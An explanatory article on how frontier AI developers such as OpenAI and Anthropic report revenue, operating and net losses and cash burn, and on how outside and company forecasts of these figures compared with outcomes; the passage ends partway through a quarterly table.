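# Forecasting AI developers' revenue and losses together

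## What do revenue, loss and cash burn mean for an AI developer?

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have the best-documented finances. They earn money from subscriptions and from charging businesses for the text their models read and write. Their largest cost is compute, meaning the chips, servers and data-centre time used to train and run models. Much of that compute takes years to build, so the companies commit to it based on a guess about future demand. The people who finance them rely on forecasts of their sales and losses. A company can sell more than it expected and still lose more than expected.

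OpenAI's 2025 results look like an example of this. That summer, the company showed investors a forecast of about $13 billion in sales, $22 billion in spending and a $9 billion loss, according to Fortune (2025), which drew on documents that *The Wall Street Journal* had obtained. In June 2026 the blogger Ed Zitron, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, published figures from the audited accounts, which the *Financial Times* verified. Revenue was $13.07 billion, slightly above the forecast, but costs were about $34 billion and the loss from operations was $20.9 billion, more than twice the forecast loss. Other reports put the loss for the same year at $38.5 billion, $60.4 billion and about $8 billion. The differences between these figures are a matter of accounting.

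### Counting revenue

Recognised revenue is the sales a company books in its accounts for a specific past period, such as a quarter. Run-rate revenue, or annualised revenue, is recent revenue scaled up to a year. It is an informal measure with no standard method. Companies may start from a quarter, a month or a single day, as Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*.

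When a company is growing fast, its annualised run-rate is much higher than the revenue it recognises for the year. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Growing Fast. Its Losses Are Growing Faster* points out that OpenAI claimed $20 billion of annualised revenue in 2025 but recognised $13.07 billion. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run-rate of $9 billion and recognised $4.6 billion for the year. This doesn't necessarily mean that either company exaggerated, because when sales rise every month, December's sales multiplied by twelve exceed the year's total.

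A run-rate also depends on how the company calculates it. OpenAI adds its income from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of how much customers will use its products (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). The company declined to explain its calculation to Forlini. In October 2026 it reported a run-rate of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). Recognised revenue for a past quarter cannot change like that unless the company restates its accounts.

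Developers also differ in how they book sales through cloud partners. Many businesses buy Claude or OpenAI's models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and the partner keeps part of the price. A developer that books such a sale gross records everything the customer paid as revenue and the partner's share as a cost. A developer that books it net records only the part it keeps. US accounting rules permit either, depending on which company counts as the main provider. Patience (2026), in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, reports that Anthropic books gross, while OpenAI treats Microsoft as the main provider for sales through Microsoft's cloud and books only its own cut. On a $1 sale, Anthropic would show $1 of revenue and OpenAI about 20 cents.

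Patience wrote in June 2026, before Anthropic had published a prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Anthropic published its prospectus in October, and *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) used it to confirm that Anthropic books cloud-marketplace sales gross. OpenAI has published no such document, so its side of the comparison is still based on press reports.

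If two developers each keep 20 cents of a $1 sale and spend 30 cents on running the model and on research, both lose 10 cents. The one that books the full $1 as revenue (gross) reports a loss equal to 10% of revenue, while the one that books only its 20 cents (net) reports 50%. The accounting method changes ratios to revenue but not the dollar loss. Anthropic's $17.0 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and OpenAI's $10 billion are therefore not quite comparable, though their operating losses are much closer to comparable.

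### From revenue to the operating loss

An income statement starts with revenue and subtracts costs in stages. The first is serving cost, also called inference cost, which is what a company pays to run finished models for its customers. The nearest line in OpenAI's accounts is "cost of revenue". Gross margin is the share of revenue left after serving cost. If all of OpenAI's cost of revenue is counted as serving cost, its gross margin was 28% in 2024 and about 43% in 2025. Gross margin also depends on how a company books its costs. According to Patience, Anthropic records its cloud partners' share under sales and marketing, so it doesn't reduce Anthropic's gross margin.

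Research and development comes next. It includes research compute, which is the compute used for experiments and for training future models. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, more than its revenue. Microsoft, its main compute supplier and one of its investors, received $10.59 billion of that spending, which Zitron believes was most likely the cost of training models. The other $8.6 billion would have to cover research staff and any other suppliers. Sales and marketing come after that, then general administration. Staff pay has no line of its own because each employee's pay is counted under their department.

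Revenue minus all these costs is the operating result, called an operating loss when it is negative. It excludes interest, tax and changes in the value of financial instruments. The table shows OpenAI's accounts down to the operating result and the lines below it. The figures are Zitron's, except the interest line and the 2025 total for other holders, which were derived by arithmetic.

| OpenAI, $ billion | 2024 | 2025 |
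|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| **Operating loss** | **8.78** | **20.92** |
| Revaluation of investors' instruments | none reported | 41.55 loss |
| Interest and other items, net | 0.06 loss | 2.12 gain |
| **Net loss** | **8.84** | **60.35** |
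| Part allotted to other holders | 3.74 | 21.82 |
| **Net loss attributable to OpenAI** | **5.09** | **38.53** |

Companies often also publish an "adjusted" operating loss, which leaves out costs they consider unrepresentative, usually stock pay (the shares employees receive as part of their wages). OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the third quarter of 2026 was $10.9 billion. That excludes $2.6 billion of stock pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on *The Wall Street Journal*. Adding the two gives the $13.5 billion operating loss that Dina (2026) reports for the same quarter in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. Readers who saw the first figure in November and the second in December could easily have concluded that OpenAI's position had worsened by $2.6 billion.

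Anthropic's adjustment turns a loss into a profit. The company reported an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter. In its prospectus, quoted in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, it attributes the loss to $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice and at high prices, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. Its adjusted measure excludes the donation charges and stock pay, and shows a profit of 15% of revenue, or about $2.5 billion, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Both measures rightly include the short-term compute, since Anthropic paid for it and used it.

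### Net loss and the price of the company's own shares

In 2025 OpenAI booked a charge of $41.55 billion that was separate from its operating loss and twice as large. The charge arose because many investors held convertible interests, which are claims that can turn into shares. US accounting rules treated these claims as liabilities, things the company owes, and required OpenAI to restate their value as the company's own value changed.

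Suppose an investor pays $1 billion for a claim on 1% of a company worth $100 billion. If the company's value rises to $300 billion, the claim is worth $3 billion. The company now owes something worth $2 billion more, so it books a $2 billion loss, even though it hasn't paid anyone anything. As Cape Fear Advisors writes in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, "The investor's gain is the issuer's charge." Amazon recorded a $12.3 billion increase in one quarter of 2026, mostly from its large stake in Anthropic.

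Good news about a company's prospects can increase its net loss, because a rise in the value of its convertible notes can be recorded as a loss. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about 14 times what it had been a year earlier, and its net loss was $80.7 billion. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, attributes $72.4 billion of that loss to the rising value of convertible notes and similar instruments, and another $8.8 billion to related agreements. The operating loss was $693 million. A forecaster who predicted Anthropic's sales and compute bills correctly but not its valuation would still have got the net loss wrong by tens of billions of dollars.

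The step from $60.35 billion to $38.53 billion in OpenAI's accounts divides the 2025 loss among owners, and the loss of the whole business is still $60.35 billion. A parent company normally adds up all the revenue and costs of the businesses it controls, then assigns part of the result to outsiders who own a share of those businesses. OpenAI assigned $17.87 billion of its loss to one group of such holders and $3.95 billion to another. Nobody outside the company seems to know why it assigned those amounts. Zitron declined to speculate, and Cape Fear Advisors, in *OpenAI, adding it up*, agrees that the arithmetic is clear but the meaning is not.

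How fast losses grew also depends on which measure of loss is used. Zitron's "nearly 8X" compares OpenAI's attributable net losses of $5.09 billion in 2024 and $38.53 billion in 2025. The operating loss grew by a factor of 2.4, more slowly than revenue, and fell from 237% of revenue to 160%. Partial-year figures also depend on the measure. A letter to OpenAI from US Senator Elizabeth Warren cited a net loss of $13.5 billion for the first half of 2025 and an estimated $11.5 billion for the third quarter. Together these exceed the operating loss for the entire year, which makes sense only if they include items below the operating line.

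### Cash burn

Cash burn is the net cash a company uses in a period, excluding new money from investors and lenders. It bears most directly on how long the company can keep operating. OpenAI's cash burn in 2025 was about $8 billion, roughly $13 billion less than its operating loss.

Stock pay explains part of the gap, because it is an expense on the income statement but uses no cash. Compute credits explain another part. Microsoft had provided some of its backing as cloud credits, so OpenAI could cover compute expenses without spending cash. Unpaid bills have the same effect until they are paid, and OpenAI owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of the year. The reports of the $8 billion figure do not break down the gap by cause.

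TechSpot incorrectly presents $8 billion as the net loss without the one-time accounting charge. Subtracting the $41.55 billion charge from the $60.35 billion loss leaves $18.8 billion. Getting close to $8 billion also requires removing stock pay and compute credits, which are recurring costs. Employees who receive shares this year will expect shares or money next year, and the developer will have to pay for computing when its credits run out.

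OpenAI ended 2025 with just over $50 billion in assets, almost half of it cash. If it burned $8 billion a year, that cash would last about three years. If it burned cash equal to its whole operating loss, the cash would last little more than one year.

Cash burn can also exceed losses. Companies pay for equipment up front but spread the cost over several years in their accounts, and a supplier may want a deposit long before it delivers any compute. Dina reports that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast. It burned roughly $3.7 billion in the first quarter, which leaves an average of nearly $14 billion for each of the other three. Its adjusted operating losses, which like cash burn exclude stock pay, were $10.1 billion in the second quarter and $10.9 billion in the third. Any gap that kept cash burn below these losses in 2025 had closed by the second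 half of 2026.

Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion and a net loss of $104 billion over the first nine months of 2026, yet its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. Operating cash flow leaves out spending on equipment, so the company could still have burned cash overall in that period.

Revenue, loss and cash burn all exclude purchase commitments, which are signed obligations to buy or lease something later. Anthropic's amended prospectus lists about $895.4 billion of these commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. A commitment appears on the income statement only as the company uses what it ordered. Until then, a forecast of next year's loss has to draw on the notes to the accounts, where commitments are disclosed.

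### Favourable and unfavourable surprises

A surprise is the outcome minus the forecast. It is favourable when revenue comes in above the forecast or the loss below it, and unfavourable otherwise. For the operating loss the two are tied together by subtraction, since the loss is costs minus revenue:

surprise in loss = surprise in costs − surprise in revenue

If a company's revenue and loss are both higher than forecast, its costs must have exceeded the forecast by more than its revenue did. In 2025, OpenAI's revenue was $0.07 billion above forecast and its costs were $12 billion above, so its loss was about $11.9 billion larger than forecast.

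| Revenue | Loss | What costs did | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above forecast | Smaller than forecast | Rose by less than the extra revenue, or fell | Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 |
| Above forecast | Larger than forecast | Rose by more than the extra revenue | OpenAI, 2025, on operating loss |
| Below forecast | Smaller than forecast | Fell by more than the missing revenue | A developer whose new data centre opens late |
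| Below forecast | Larger than forecast | Rose, or fell by less than the missing revenue | OpenAI, late 2026 |

Anthropic told investors to expect $10.9 billion of revenue and an operating profit of $559 million in the second quarter of 2026, as Patience reported at the time. Actual revenue was $11.6 billion and operating profit was $974 million. Profit beat the forecast because revenue was $0.66 billion higher than expected, while costs were only about $0.24 billion higher than the forecast implied.

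Suppose a developer forecasts $20 billion of revenue and $30 billion of costs, but a large data centre then opens six months late. The developer has to turn customers away and earns only $18 billion, but it pays no rent on the site until it opens, and its costs come to $25 billion. Its loss is $7 billion instead of the forecast $10 billion. The smaller loss would not be good news if the customers went to a competitor.

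OpenAI's revenue run-rate was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly 20% below internal expectations, as Forlini reports from *The Wall Street Journal*, and its expected cash burn for the year was far above forecast. These two figures can't be combined, because the run-rate is a snapshot of sales scaled up to a year, while the cash burn covers a full year. The subtraction above works only when revenue, costs and loss cover the same period on the same accounting basis.

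That condition is a problem for the 2025 example too. Investors saw a forecast of $22 billion in spending, but the accounts show $34 billion, a difference of $12 billion. OpenAI's operating loss that year exceeded its cash burn by about $13 billion. The two differences are nearly the same size, which suggests that the forecast left out stock pay, compute credits and other non-cash costs, even though Fortune's report describes the result as a net loss. If so, the $9 billion forecast should be compared with the $8 billion of cash burn, and OpenAI's 2025 belongs in the first row of the table.

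## How accurate were outside forecasts of AI revenue?

Outside forecasters have mostly forecast AI developers' run-rate revenue, and hardly any have publicly forecast losses. Revenue forecasts are easy to check because the press regularly reports new run-rate figures, whereas OpenAI's operating loss for 2025 came out only in June 2026. Most of the revenue forecasts were too low, but two were well above the outcome.

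### The AI Digest survey for 2025

In December 2024 AI Digest, a website about AI progress, invited people to make eleven forecasts about the end of 2025, including one of the combined run-rate revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The 421 participants came mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and X posts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, helped analyse the results and found that 73% of participants said they had some professional or academic experience in AI. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

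The forecasters expected a lot from AI, and their median forecasts were close on most of the technical benchmarks. But their median forecast for revenue was $16 billion, and actual revenue was $30.4 billion.

Some participants may have forecast too low because they misread the question and estimated the year's recognised revenue instead of the December run-rate. Epoch AI thinks this explains little of the underestimate. Of the 33 participants who explained their reasoning, nine referred to annualised revenue, two clearly meant the full year, and the rest were vague about which they meant.

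Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who finished third in the survey, misread the revenue question as asking for total 2025 sales and forecast $17 billion. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra recalls thinking at first that the misreading explained the miss, since total sales were very close to $17 billion. But Cotra had reached the forecast by multiplying the starting figure AI Digest supplied, which was a run-rate, so the forecast was a run-rate too.

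AI Digest's starting figure of $4.7 billion for the three companies' current run-rate was out of date, because the OpenAI part dated from August 2024. By December, OpenAI was at about $5.5 billion and Anthropic at about $0.9 billion, or $6.4 billion together. Many participants wrote that they expected revenue to grow two to three times in a year. Epoch AI applied the top of that range to the corrected baseline and got $19.2 billion, still $11 billion below the actual figure, because revenue had grown about 4.8 times.

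The median forecast's $14.4 billion miss can be split in a similar way. The forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the old baseline, and 3.4 times the corrected baseline is about $22 billion. By this arithmetic, the outdated baseline accounts for roughly $6 billion of the miss, and the underestimate of growth accounts for the rest.

The same question ran on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. In an early snapshot of *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024), seven forecasters had a median of $15.7 billion. The middle half of their probability lay between $8.7 billion and $29.8 billion, and the outcome fell just outside that range. By the time 13 people had taken part, the estimate was $29.8 billion. That later estimate is weak evidence of foresight, because the question stayed open until the last day of 2025 and forecasters could follow the news as it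 came in.

### Forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) includes AI scientists, economists, people from industry, and superforecasters, who have strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue run-rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). By Todd's count, the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

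Anthropic's run-rate has since grown to about $81 billion on 31 October, according to a company filing reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), and OpenAI's had grown to about $50 billion by the end of November. The combined total is about $131 billion.

The sum mixes two accounting methods, because Anthropic counts cloud sales gross and OpenAI counts them net. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that the $70 billion figure OpenAI gave investors in September was an attempt to restate its revenue using Anthropic's method. With that figure, the total is $151 billion. The superforecasters' estimates were too low on either basis.

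The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* describes an unusually fast route to very powerful AI, but its revenue figures were also too low. Its largest AI company has a revenue run-rate of $38 billion in September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic's at around $65 billion that month, even though he judges that events overall have moved only 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

A stricter measure, which counts sales from January to December instead of the run-rate, gives a similar result. Manifold, a play-money prediction market, uses this measure in its market on the scenario's predictions, including whether its leading company would earn more than $45 billion in 2026. Anthropic booked $28.6 billion in the second and third quarters. If its sales hold at October's rate, the fourth quarter will add about $20 billion, taking the year past $45 billion even without the first quarter.

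People in the industry did no better. *Cerebral valley conference ai anonymous survey* reports that more than 300 founders, investors and others at the Cerebral Valley AI conference gave a median forecast of $30 billion for OpenAI's run-rate at the end of 2026. OpenAI's run-rate was already $50 billion a month before then.

Prediction markets had very few participants, so their forecasts are poor evidence of what informed people believed. On Manifold's *Anthropic Revenue in 2026*, five traders put about 60% on a total below $20 billion, which Anthropic passed within two quarters. Fourteen traders on Manifold's *Will Anthropic's revenue run rate overtake OpenAI's in 2026* (2026) gave it a 45% chance when Anthropic had just reached $14 billion. Anthropic has since overtaken OpenAI under either accounting method. The 82.5% forecast on Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic have revenue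 of at least $100B* (2025), which concerns 2027, came from two people.

AI Digest ran its survey again for 2026. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the survey covers benchmark scores, revenues, public opinion and "uplift", meaning how much AI helps people do their work. The survey closed in January 2026, and the revenue question can't be settled until the year ends.

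Cotra has published a separate forecast for the same date, with a median of $110 billion in combined revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. Cotra describes the median as a roughly fivefold increase, but it is 3.6 times Cotra's starting figure of $30.5 billion. A fivefold increase would give about $152 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue has already passed the median without xAI, though it remains well inside the range.

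### Forecasts that were too high

Todd's own forecast, as a member of the LEAP panel, was $225 billion of "frontier revenue" by the end of 2026. The latest total for OpenAI and Anthropic is $131 billion, or 58% of that, and would have to rise by more than 70% in about a month to reach his forecast. Using OpenAI's $70 billion figure raises the share to two-thirds. Other specialist developers would add little, since *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts each of them below $1 billion a year. Todd concedes that the forecast may prove too optimistic but notes that the outcome is still within the range he gave.

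Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the essay *Situational Awareness*, had made the same kind of mistake two years earlier. Manifold's *When will OpenAI's revenue run rate exceed $10B?* quotes his reasoning that OpenAI's run-rate had doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion in the six months to February 2024, and would reach about $10 billion by late 2024 or early 2025 if the trend held. But doubling every six months would have brought it to only $8 billion by February 2025. The actual run-rate was about $5.5 billion at the end of 2024 and $13 billion by August 2025.

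Both forecasts depended on fast growth continuing, and the pace has changed several times. You and Bye calculate that the two companies' combined run-rate grew at a yearly rate of 3.1 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and 7.5 times in the first part of 2026, when it rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August. They suggest that growth may have jumped in 2026 because coding agents, AI systems that write software with little supervision, became good enough for wide use.

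They also saw a possible slowdown. The total nearly doubled in the first quarter, to about $55 billion, and then took around four months to double again. Since August it has grown by only about a quarter. If it had kept doubling every four months, it would have been near $175 billion by November. Anthropic warns in its filing that its growth may slow sharply (Ehsan 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*).

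The table compares the main forecasts with what happened. A ratio above 1 means the forecast was too low. For forecasts that run to the end of 2026, the table uses the latest available run-rate as the outcome.

| Forecaster | Whose run-rate, and when | Forecast, $ billion | Outcome, $ billion | Outcome ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | OpenAI, around the end of 2024 | 10 | 5.5 | 0.6 |
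| AI Digest median | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | 16 | 30.4 | 1.9 |
| Cotra | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | 17 | 30.4 | 1.8 |
| Conference audience | OpenAI, end of 2026 | 30 | 50 | 1.7 |
| *AI 2027* | Largest AI company, September 2026 | 38 | 65 | 1.7 |
| LEAP superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | 90 | 131 | 1.5 |
| Cotra | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2026 | 110 | 131, without xAI | 1.2 |
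| Todd | "Frontier revenue", end of 2026 | 225 | 131, OpenAI and Anthropic only | 0.6 |

These eight tests are not independent, because several of the misses for 2026 are mainly due to Anthropic's faster-than-expected growth. Anthropic ended 2025 at $9 billion, and press reports cited by Epoch AI suggested that the company projected growth of four times or less for 2026. Fourfold growth would have taken it to $36 billion, or $86 billion combined with OpenAI's $50 billion, which is very close to what the superforecasters expected. Anthropic had instead grown ninefold by the end of October.

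Extending Anthropic's past growth would have come closer, but people found the result hard to believe. In the discussion under *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), someone replying on the AI Futures Project's side used straight trend lines to project $100 billion for Anthropic and $60 billion for OpenAI by the end of 2026. They doubted this result because Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI, so to sell that much more, it would have to take compute away from research or earn much higher margins. The objection was reasonable, and it is one of the few cases where an outside forecaster connected revenue to costs.

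### Losses, margins and cash burn

Public surveys, panels and prediction markets include almost no forecasts of losses. The closest is a Manifold question, "Will OpenAI make a profit in 2024?", listed at 1% on the page for Manifold's *OpenAI 2027 revenue*. The traders were right that a profit was unlikely, but the question didn't cover the size of the loss, which was $8.78 billion on operations.

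Neither AI Digest survey covered losses. LEAP asked about AI companies as businesses in late 2025, but the highlights in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* don't mention margins or cash burn. They cover company value per employee, the hiring of junior staff and the capacity of large data centres.

Part of the reason is probably that a forecasting question needs an agreed answer soon after its deadline. The companies often disclose or leak run-rates, but losses come out later and, as with OpenAI's 2025 results, in several versions. Somebody writing a question about losses would have to choose a measure in advance and then wait months for the accounts.

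One paper, *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026), does model revenue and losses together. It calculates how much revenue OpenAI and Anthropic would need in ten years' time to justify their valuations. In its main scenario, margins turn positive in the third year. The cash used before then has a present value of $3.2 billion for OpenAI and $5.9 billion for Anthropic. By comparison, OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 alone.

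A harsher scenario spreads a loss forecast evenly over OpenAI's first five years. With a 40% margin once the business matures, this raises the revenue OpenAI needs in year ten from $347 billion to $443 billion. The paper applies no such loss to Anthropic. The scenario tests how much losses affect the valuation, and it can't be scored as a forecast because it includes no probabilities.

Revenue figures alone don't show whether growth was profitable. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, reports that Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion from the second quarter to the third, while its costs rose by about $6.9 billion, which turned an operating profit into a loss.

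Revenue can also grow because a company sells below cost. Manifold's *OpenAI reaches $100B revenue in 2028?* has a rule meant to exclude such growth, with MoviePass as the example. MoviePass was an American company that sold cinema subscriptions far too cheaply and covered the difference with investors' money. Under that rule, OpenAI should not count as having reached $100 billion if it gets there that way in 2027 and then collapses. Someone must then decide afterwards how much of the revenue was subsidy, which is hard without a figure for margins.

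Revenue forecasts also leave out purchase commitments. In the filing that gave its $81 billion run-rate, Anthropic said it expects to incur $451.6 billion of its commitments and leases by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes. A forecaster who predicted the $81 billion exactly would have received a perfect score even without considering how Anthropic would pay for them.

It is also impossible to tell from this record whether errors in revenue forecasts and errors in loss forecasts go together, because nobody asked the AI Digest forecasters about losses. They underestimated 2025 revenue by nearly half, but they may have expected small losses because they expected modest spending, or large losses because they expected sales too weak to cover the compute bills.

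## How did the companies' own forecasts of revenue and losses turn out?

When raising money, OpenAI and Anthropic show investors forecasts of revenue alongside forecasts of losses or cash burn. Journalists have obtained many of these documents, mostly OpenAI's, so the companies have a record of paired forecasts that outside forecasters lack. OpenAI's forecasts of revenue a year ahead have been fairly accurate, but its forecasts of cash burn have not. At the start of 2025, it forecast that it would burn $8 billion in 2026, and it now expects to burn $45 billion that year. Anthropic has had higher revenue and smaller losses than it planned.

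### OpenAI in 2024 and 2025

In September 2024 OpenAI expected revenue of $3.7 billion for the year and a loss of $5 billion, according to Fortune (2024), which drew on reporting by *The New York Times*. Revenue came to $3.70 billion, though this was not hard to forecast with almost three-quarters of the year gone. The loss is harder to check because the forecast left out stock pay, while the audited operating loss of $8.78 billion includes it. OpenAI's attributable net loss of $5.09 billion is close to the forecast, but this is probably a coincidence, since that figure includes stock pay and leaves out the $3.74 billion that OpenAI assigned to other holders.

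The same documents forecast revenue of $11.6 billion for 2025. Advisor Perspectives' *OpenAI Expects Revenue Will Triple to $12.7 Billion This Year* (2025) reports that the forecast was $12.7 billion by March 2025, and by the summer it was about $13 billion. OpenAI's actual revenue was $13.07 billion, which was 13% above the first forecast, 3% above the second and less than 1% above the third.

OpenAI's forecast of its 2025 cash burn also rose during the year, from about $7 billion to about $9 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* (2025). The company burned about $8 billion, roughly $1 billion more than the early forecast and $1 billion less than the summer one. Its sales were slightly higher than both forecasts.

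The summer forecast also indicates that the $9 billion loss OpenAI showed investors that year was a forecast of cash burn. Smith (2025), in *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028*, calls it a net loss, while The Decoder lists $9 billion as the year's cash outflow. The two reports almost certainly describe the same projections, because both put OpenAI's expected cash burn in 2026 at 57% of revenue. Smith reports that percentage directly, and The Decoder reports $17 billion of burn on $30 billion of revenue.

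The totals were close partly because errors cancelled out. Early in 2025 OpenAI expected $8 billion from ChatGPT subscriptions and $3 billion from agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. By the summer it expected almost $10 billion from ChatGPT and about $1 billion from agents. Costs were further off. OpenAI expected to spend over $9 billion on training models, about $2 billion above its budget, and its adjusted gross margin was 33% when it had aimed for 46%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026). (The adjusted margin is the company's own measure, and it is lower than the 43% that the audited accounts imply.)

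Unpaid bills may explain why cash burn still stayed below the summer forecast. If OpenAI had paid its $3.64 billion in outstanding Microsoft bills before the year ended, it would have burned nearly $12 billion, more than either forecast. That figure overstates the problem, since every company always owes its suppliers something, but the date of one payment could reverse a $1 billion surprise in cash burn.

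### OpenAI's forecasts to 2030

OpenAI revised its projections for the rest of the decade at least twice between early 2025 and early 2026. The yearly figures come from The Decoder, which cites *The Information*, a technology news site. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly plans to grow revenue from $4 billion to $174 billion* covers the first set. The table lists each version by the date the press reported it. Negative cash flow means cash burn.

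| $ billion | Revenue, early 2025 | Revenue, Sept 2025 | Revenue, Feb 2026 | Cash flow, early 2025 | Cash flow, Sept 2025 | Cash flow, Feb 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13 | 13 | 13.1 (actual) | −7 | −9 | −8 (actual) |
| 2026 | 29 | 30 | 30 | −8 | −17 | −25 |
| 2027 | 54 | 60 | 62 | −20 | −35 | −57 |
| 2028 | 86 | 100 | — | −11 | −47 | −85 |
| 2029 | 125 | 145 | — | +12 | −8 | −51 |
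| 2030 | 174 | 200 | 284 | +41 | +38 | +39 |

OpenAI twice raised its forecasts of revenue and cash burn together. In September 2025, it added about $80 billion to its expected burn through 2029, for a total of $115 billion, even though ChatGPT's sales were growing faster than it had projected, The Information reported. In February 2026, it raised its five-year revenue forecast by about 27% and its forecast of cumulative burn through 2030 by about $111 billion.

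In all three versions, OpenAI expected to bring in about $40 billion more cash than it spent in 2030. Each revision raised the amount of cash it expected to burn before then, and the expected first year of positive cash flow moved from 2029 to 2030.

The September projections were soon out of date. Smith notes that OpenAI drew them up before it signed its latest computing deals, which brought its commitments to as much as $1.4 trillion over eight years. A reader in November 2025 could have known that the cash burn forecast was too low, but not by how much.

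Smith also reports that OpenAI expected an operating loss of about $74 billion in 2028. The burn forecast for that year in the September table is $47 billion. Operating loss and burn are different measures, so the $27 billion difference is not a forecasting error.

OpenAI made a later set of projections in July 2026, in a presentation for a computing deal. It projected revenue of about $36 billion for 2026 and $350 billion for 2030. *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿* (鲍, 2026) gives the total for the five years as about $840 billion. Projected free cash flow for the same period was negative $278 billion. Adding up the earlier forecasts over the same five years makes all four versions comparable. The last column is revenue minus net cash flow, a rough figure for cash spending.

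| Forecast | Revenue, 2026–2030, $ billion | Net cash flow, 2026–2030, $ billion | Implied spending, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 468 | +14 | 454 |
| September 2025 | 535 | −69 | 604 |
| February 2026 | about 680 | −179 | about 860 |
| July 2026 | 840 | −278 | about 1,120 |

The February revenue total is the September total plus the 27% increase, because the press did not report OpenAI's figures for 2028 and 2029. In about a year and a half, OpenAI raised its five-year revenue forecast by 80% and its implied spending by almost 150%. For every extra dollar of revenue it expected, it planned to spend about $2.20 more in the first revision, $1.80 in the second and $1.60 in the third. A forecaster who had known in early 2025 that OpenAI's revenue forecasts would rise by $370 billion, but assumed its spending plan would stay the same, would have expected a very large cash surplus.

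OpenAI's July figures were reported in September as a mild improvement. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, points out that the company's May projection had been worse, at about $305 billion of negative free cash flow. But the yearly figures from February add up to only $179 billion for the same five years, so the projected outflow rose by about $126 billion between February and May and then fell by $27 billion by July. Some of the rise may come from a change of definition, because the February figures are for "cash burn" and the later ones are for "free cash flow".

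Stan points out that OpenAI's projected spending on compute rose while its burn forecast fell. In February, OpenAI publicly told investors it was targeting about $600 billion of compute by 2030. The July presentation lists $856 billion for computing power and infrastructure, slightly more than the total revenue OpenAI expects in the period. Stan warns that the two figures may not cover the same categories. Partners finance much of the construction, so the cost doesn't appear in OpenAI's free cash flow until OpenAI pays them to use what they build.

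### OpenAI's 2026, quarter by quarter

In February, OpenAI planned for $30 billion of revenue and $25 billion of cash burn in 2026. It burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter on revenue of $5.7 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in first quarter of 2026, The Information reports* (2026). At that rate, it would have burned about $15 billion over the year. In June, OpenAI still forecast a burn of $25 billion for the year, according to 龙 (2026), in *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*.

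For the same quarter, 龙 gives an operating loss of $9.3 billion, including more than $2.3 billion of stock pay. Without stock pay, the adjusted loss was about $7 billion, which can be compared with the adjusted losses that OpenAI reported for the next two quarters.

| OpenAI, 2026, $ billion | Revenue | Operating loss, with stock pay | Adjusted operating loss | Costs, without stock pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
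| First quarter | 5.7 | 9.3 | about 7.0 | about 12.7 |
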